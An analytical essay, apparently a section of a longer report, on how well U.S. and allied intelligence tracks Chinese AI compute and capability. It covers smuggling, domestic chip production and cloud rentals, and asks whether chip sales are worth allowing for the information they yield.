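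In its latest annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and says China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. It says China has made progress in spreading AI because of its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gave the Senate the same judgment in almost the same words on March 18, 2026 (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

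A forecaster learns very little from the assessment. Its section on AI gives no estimate of China's compute or capability lag and doesn't name a Chinese developer. The 2030 goal was already public, since Beijing announced it in 2017. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) finds that the assessment covers AI much more than it did in 2024 or 2025, but most of the added coverage is about what AI could do in war and the economy.

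The agencies are far more specific about weapons than about AI. Adams told Congress in the 2026 *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency* that China had about 900 short-range ballistic missiles and 400 intercontinental ones, and probably more than 600 nuclear warheads. The passage on Chinese technology only lists AI among the fields China wants to dominate. The agencies may have equally precise figures for AI chips and be keeping them secret, or they may not have them. Both the annual assessment and Adams's statement refer to further classified information.

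Other official bodies publish more detail, mostly from open sources. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, examines how open models help China spread AI through its factories and logistics networks. One commission member, Michael Kuiken, said in May 2025, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). This is a sensible assumption because companies everywhere have unreleased models, but Kuiken did not present it as a finding.

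### British, European and Japanese sources

Some allied governments receive information that Washington doesn't. Japan has required export licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for two of ASML's older immersion scanners. Their officials can see which Chinese factories want which machines. The United States benefits only if they share this information. Warner says Britain, the Netherlands and France have publicly said they are reluctant to share intelligence with Washington because they fear it is becoming politicized. It isn't clear whether that affects information about chip tools.

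Britain's most visible contribution is the AI Security Institute's work with CAISI to test Chinese models. The British government also promised in March 2023 to double its funding for expertise on China. In Japan, the parties in Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's coalition agreed in October 2025 to create a national intelligence bureau. Neither announcement shows how much of the work concerns AI.

The European Union has a source of information that depends directly on trade. Under its AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the European Commission if training took more than 10^25 operations, and must document the compute it used. Kimi K3.1 Pro would exceed that threshold if Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. If Chinese developers comply, European officials will have figures that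 outsiders can't get from a model's weights. But none of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories of the accompanying code of practice in 2025, and a developer that stays out of the European market doesn't have to report anything.

### Proposals for better technology intelligence

Several U.S. government bodies now track Chinese AI. The CIA created a center for technology in 2021 and houses the Open Source Enterprise, which collects public information. The director of national intelligence has an office for economic security and emerging technology. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and the White House to work together on intelligence about advanced foreign AI projects. In August 2025, senators asked the Commerce Department how it would use CAISI to examine DeepSeek and other Chinese models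 (U.S. Senate, 2025).

The Cipher Brief article proposes turning the director's office into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, which would combine secret and public information and deal with companies on the agencies' behalf. The article also proposes giving more BIS staff security clearances, so that the people who read license applications could tell the agencies what to look for. Its most practical suggestion may be to let intelligence experts talk to American companies more easily. The experts must now go through a burdensome approval process, because the agencies treat such conversations as collecting foreign intelligence. If an expert had been free to phone an AI researcher in November 2024, the expert might have learned within an hour what the R1 preview meant.

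Fist wants a technical team in government that would predict the abilities of unreleased foreign models, interpret information about foreign chips, and combine secret intelligence with what American developers know. He suggested putting it in the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI two months later. CAISI already tests released models, so this would considerably expand its work. It might also make CAISI's reports harder to check, because forecasters can't examine an intercepted message the way they can repeat a benchmark.

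Fist also thinks the government employs too few people who have worked on the largest models. He notes that the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project. Age is a crude measure of expertise, but most people with recent experience training such models work for private companies, which can pay them far more.

There is less agreement about whether to create a separate agency for open sources. Supporters told Merchant that it could adopt new technology faster, while opponents feared that it would take resources from existing agencies. Frederick Kagan of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, would instead have the government make better use of outside research, and there is plenty on Chinese AI. In June 2025, for example, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, published the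 addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centers. But an agency has an advantage even when it reads the same websites as a think tank, because it can save the pages without publishing a report that prompts their owners to delete them.

Carmen Medina, a former deputy director of intelligence at the CIA, has proposed testing what classified information adds by having analysts who use only open sources compete for several years with colleagues who have top-secret clearances. Chinese AI would suit this contest because both groups could forecast the release date and benchmark scores of the next DeepSeek or Moonshot model, and everyone could see who was closer.

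## Adding up the estimates, and whether trade is worth keeping for its information

At the start of 2026, Chinese developers probably had about 3 million H100-equivalents at their disposal, counting the chips they owned and the chips they rented. The total has four parts:

*total compute = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips + rented chips*

### Working the sum

ChinaTalk has published a 90% range for each part. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is higher, partly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. The table uses Epoch AI's figure for smuggling and ChinaTalk's for everything else, in H100-equivalents:

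| Part | Low | Central | High | Share of the total spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | 5% |
| Domestic production | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1.1 million | 17% |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million | 41% |
| Rented chips | 600,000 | 1.03 million | 1.8 million | 37% |
| Total | 1.85 million | 3.05 million | 5.07 million | 100% |

The range in the bottom row is too wide, because the four estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. If their errors are independent, an analyst can square the distance from each estimate's central value to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root. Doing this for the low and high ends gives a range of roughly 2.4 million to 4.3 million.

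The errors may not be fully independent, because analysts can put the same chip in two parts of the sum. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000, which have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, as possibly smuggled. However, Alibaba rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (2026). If the missing chips are in a Malaysian building that Nvidia didn't visit, they may belong in the estimate of rented chips.

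The total would be far less certain with King's range for rented chips, 670,000 to 9 million. King's percentages imply that China owned between 1.1 million and 1.25 million H100-equivalents, so the total would be between just under 2 million and about 10 million. That ownership figure seems to leave out smuggled chips, because it is close to what Epoch AI's numbers imply for legal imports and domestic production alone. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of those two sources combined, which puts them at about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips raises the range to between 2.4 million and 11 million.

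The top of that range isn't believable, since Chinese companies would have to rent every chip on the world market. It is also hard to reconcile with the shortages that Chinese developers report. After releasing a model in December 2025, Zhipu had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier daily level, according to an essay published by the Asia Society. A writer who visited several Chinese laboratories became convinced that a lack of compute was holding them back (Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*). These shortages don't rule out a large rental total, because Chinese data rules make it hard to serve users in China from a data center in Malaysia. But 9 million rented H100-equivalents would give China more than four times as much compute abroad as at home.

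### Checks on the total

According to a Chinese government speech cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. If that figure is for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. The three kinds of owned chips in the table add up to 2.02 million, which is reasonably close.

The demand-side estimate of 2.8 million is weaker support than it looks. In ChinaTalk's second article, Nick Corvino calculated that Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. Corvino divided this by 55% to allow for idle time, then added 128,000 for training to get 558,000. Finally, Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any given moment, and divided by 20% to get 2.8 million.

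The 558,000 already includes idle chips, so dividing it by 20% seems to count some of the idleness twice. The chips in use would be the 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training, and dividing that total by 20% gives only 1.4 million. The answer also varies threefold across Corvino's range for the 20% figure, which runs from 10% to 30%. The near-perfect match with ChinaTalk's supply count may therefore be luck.

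Newer evidence suggests the smuggling figure is too low. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is over a million chips. That total also covers most of 2026, so it doesn't directly contradict Epoch AI's 660,000 for the end of 2025.

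Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from customs data. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's data but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary ones. The researchers count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. Customs data don't show which chips were inside, and some may have been legal.

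### What the November 2026 rule changes

Western sellers know most about legal imports, which were already the most certain part of the total. Perfect sales records through the end of 2025 would have narrowed the total's spread by only 5%. Such records would help more for 2026, because it is unclear which Nvidia models Chinese companies bought that year.

The rule on rented chips affects a large and uncertain part of the sum. If every rental ended, the central estimate would fall by a third, from 3.05 million to 2.02 million. Some rentals will probably continue under license, in small data centers or through shell companies. Stan reports that the Commerce Department has threatened penalties, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

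There are early signs of a contraction. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the $80,000 per B200 that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, that would have rented about 157,000 B200s, or 350,000 H100-equivalents. Some of this business may not have been for Chinese customers, and much of it was probably for future capacity.

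China's own factories could make up for the loss of rented compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that they will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, slightly more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for the rented total. If all the rentals disappeared, Chinese developers would end the year with about as much compute as they had at the start, though of lower quality. The uncertainty would also shift to domestic production. SemiAnalysis's 2025 forecast of Huawei's 2026 output implies roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's implies 880,000, a gap larger than the whole range for domestic production up to the end of 2025.

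SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and run them in foreign data centers. Outsiders would then lose information about training first, since the owner of a data center in Malaysia can't measure the power use of one in Inner Mongolia.

### How the range affects forecasts

Forecasters use compute estimates to predict how large a model a developer could train:

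*training operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds*

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose it reaches 40% of that in practice, a training run lasts 90 days, and one developer can use 5% of China's compute. With the central total of 3.05 million H100-equivalents, the developer has 152,500 and can do about 4.7 × 10^26 operations in that run. The low total gives 2.9 × 10^26 and the high one 7.9 × 10^26.

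If leading American developers quadruple the compute in their largest training runs each year, the 2.7-fold gap equals nearly nine months of growth. Uncertainty about China's total compute therefore makes it equally uncertain when a Chinese company will be able to match a particular American training run.

The forecast depends even more on the developer's share of the total. Corvino's estimate of 128,000 H100-equivalents for training is under 5% of China's total, and more than 20 organizations share them. A company with a quarter of them would have 32,000, about 1% of China's total. Assuming 5% instead of 1% changes the forecast fivefold, almost twice as much as using the high total instead of the low one.

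Analysts also disagree about whether rented chips are useful for training. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But chips within a single Malaysian data center exchange most of their data with each other, so the distance to Beijing shouldn't matter much. Tan's evidence that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models in Southeast Asia also suggests that rented chips can be used for large runs. Rented chips therefore belong in a training forecast, though laws on sending Chinese user data abroad may limit what companies train there.

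### How model tests narrow the forecast

A model test can make some estimates of China's total compute more likely than others, though it can't establish the total. Suppose a forecaster thinks totals of 2 million and 5 million are equally likely. Tests then show that a new Chinese flagship model is four months behind the American frontier. If the forecaster would expect a result that good 60% of the time with the higher total and 20% with the lower one, the odds in favor of the higher total rise from even to 3:1.

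Distillation weakens this inference. If copying American models' answers raises the chance of a good result with little compute from 20% to 40%, the odds fall to three to two. Efficient training methods have the same effect. Training a single model also uses only a small part of China's total computing power. If Kimi K3.1 Pro took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, about 4,000 H100s could have finished the run in 90 days, and China has hundreds of times that many.

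Tests are much better at correcting forecasts of the capability lag, because they measure it directly. A forecaster who inferred a one-year lag from a compute estimate should revise that forecast after seeing Kimi K3.1 Pro test about two months behind. Forecasters still need the compute estimate to judge what happens next, such as whether Chinese developers can keep up as American training runs grow.

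In 2026 a strong Chinese model prompted the US government to look for the compute behind it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and a senior White House official accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, some of them through an unnamed party in Thailand. The Next Web reports that a few days later, enforcement officials at BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies rent chips and those whose black markets supply China. Officials had not made such a list before, though the rentals had been legal and growing for years.

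### The case for keeping ties, and what the ties actually tell

Triolo makes the most direct argument for trade as a source of information. Under the sliding scale Triolo describes, American companies could sell China chips that were some distance behind the best ones, and the limit would rise as technology improved. Nvidia would keep its Chinese customers and, through them, get some idea of what Chinese developers were building and how well Huawei's chips served them, which satellites can't show. A complete ban ends that contact, and trust between engineers can take years to rebuild.

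But companies rarely pass on what they hear. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The public learned about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek because a congressional committee obtained the records. If Washington wants trade to inform anyone besides the sellers, it has to require reports. It could get many of the same reports from companies that don't sell to China, such as owners of Southeast Asian data centers, by requiring them too.

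Selling chips also gives the seller little information about smuggling or Huawei's production, which together account for more than half the spread in the table.

### Whether US controls or Chinese policy ended the trade

Keeping ties is worth less if Beijing would have ended them anyway. The Asia Society essay, which replies to Triolo, points out that China has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014, eight years before Washington restricted AI chips. Triolo argues that the controls greatly sped up the switch to Chinese chips and drove Chinese companies to work around American suppliers.

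The purchase records support Triolo on the timing. Chinese companies kept buying American chips even though China wanted to make its own. According to ChinaTalk, they bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025, even though the H20 was a slow chip.

The Asia Society essay's own evidence also suggests that a voluntary switch to Chinese chips would have been slow. It says SMIC's most advanced process is 40% to 50% more expensive than TSMC's equivalent, with about a third of the yield. Chinese internet companies would hardly have bought many such chips if they could have kept buying Nvidia's best. Without American controls, Nvidia would probably have kept most of its Chinese customers, and continued to learn about them, for several more years.

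But lifting the controls now would not restore the old relationship. Beijing resisted both the H20 and the H200 after Washington allowed them, and another American reversal wouldn't make the supply look more reliable. Before 2025, American policy was mainly responsible for the loss of information from chip sales. Since then Beijing has been at least as responsible, although Washington alone restricted the rentals.

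### A test for buying information with chips

A government that is considering a sale partly for its information can compare what it expects to learn with what it gives away:

*net value = chance that the information changes a decision × gain from the better decision − harm from the added compute*

Nobody can reliably quantify the gain or the harm from a sale, but the formula shows what to ask. Officials should be able to say which decision the information might change, how much the information would narrow the estimate, and how much compute the sale would add. They should also check whether they could get the same information more cheaply. Revenue, diplomacy and bargaining power may still justify a sale that fails this test.

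The information a supplier gains from selling chips to a Chinese developer doesn't grow in proportion to the compute it provides. The first 10,000 chips may show which software the developer uses and where its engineers struggle. The next 100,000 add ten times as much compute, but the supplier probably learns little more from them. A small sale with strict reporting therefore yields more information relative to the compute provided than a large one.

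### H200 sales

The decision most likely to depend on better information about Chinese chips is how many H200s China may buy. Strong Chinese demand for these chips would have been useful evidence against the Trump administration's reported belief that Huawei could make millions of its own, since companies with enough good domestic chips wouldn't need so many foreign chips.

Washington learned about that demand from license applications before most of the chips had shipped. The applications covered 3.4 million chips by the end of May 2026, though some customers may have asked for more than they needed. Sellers would stop applying if BIS always refused.

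The sales would have done little to narrow the compute estimate, because China's legal stock of H200s was known to be zero before them and each sale added chips that officials had to track. The rush to approve the sales probably made tracking harder. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

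The best argument that the sales would improve knowledge of China's compute is that legal chips, the most certain part of the total, can replace smuggled ones, the least certain. Epoch AI says gray-market demand seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the H20 restrictions. It estimates that between 189,000 and 1.29 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025. If legal H200s halved smuggling from that level, the range would narrow by about 550,000. But if sales reached the maximum of 890,000 chips that IAPS calculated, China would still have a net gain of about 650,000 H100-equivalents, after subtracting the 240,000 no longer smuggled.

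The full 890,000 would increase the compute China owned at the start of 2026 by 44%. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would be enough to give DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's Colossus 2 data center had in March. Nvidia actually sold at most about 96,000 chips in the quarter to October, or 5% of the compute China owned. Even at that scale, the information alone was a poor reason to sell. Officials could learn about demand from the applications themselves, and they could learn about the chips' users only from reports they couldn't verify.

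### Cloud rental

Officials could learn much more from rentals. Complete rental records would remove the 37% of the spread that comes from rented chips and show which developers had enough chips in one place to train a large model. Officials could use that information to decide which customers to cut off, and to judge whether a new training run deserved urgent attention and how much Chinese compute depended on American chips.

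Until November 2026, though, the United States was accepting the downsides of rentals without collecting most of this information. Rented chips made up about a third of the compute available to Chinese developers, but BIS had to start its list of rental countries almost from nothing in August. Bloomberg found that Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company owned through the Cayman Islands, so a glance at the customer list would not have revealed who was using the chips. Intelligence agencies may have known more.

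The harm from renting out chips is easier to limit than the harm from selling them, provided that someone monitors how they are used. If a customer's workload looks dangerous, the provider can close the account and keep the chips. An H200 sold in Shanghai will keep working for years, whatever Washington later learns about its owner.

Licensed rentals with regular reports could be worth allowing for the information they provide, even though unreported rentals are not, at least for customers whose training runs are too small to concern the US government. BIS would have to require the reports to include the customer's ultimate owner, the number of chips and the hours they ran, and check some of this information against the provider's power use.

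They could also collect the reports without deciding how much Chinese companies may rent. ChinaTalk recommends that cloud companies check their customers and that Nvidia be required to tell the government who uses its chips in foreign-owned data centers in Southeast Asia. If the Commerce Department had finished the customer rule it proposed in January 2024, it might have had two years of records from American cloud companies by the time it restricted rentals.
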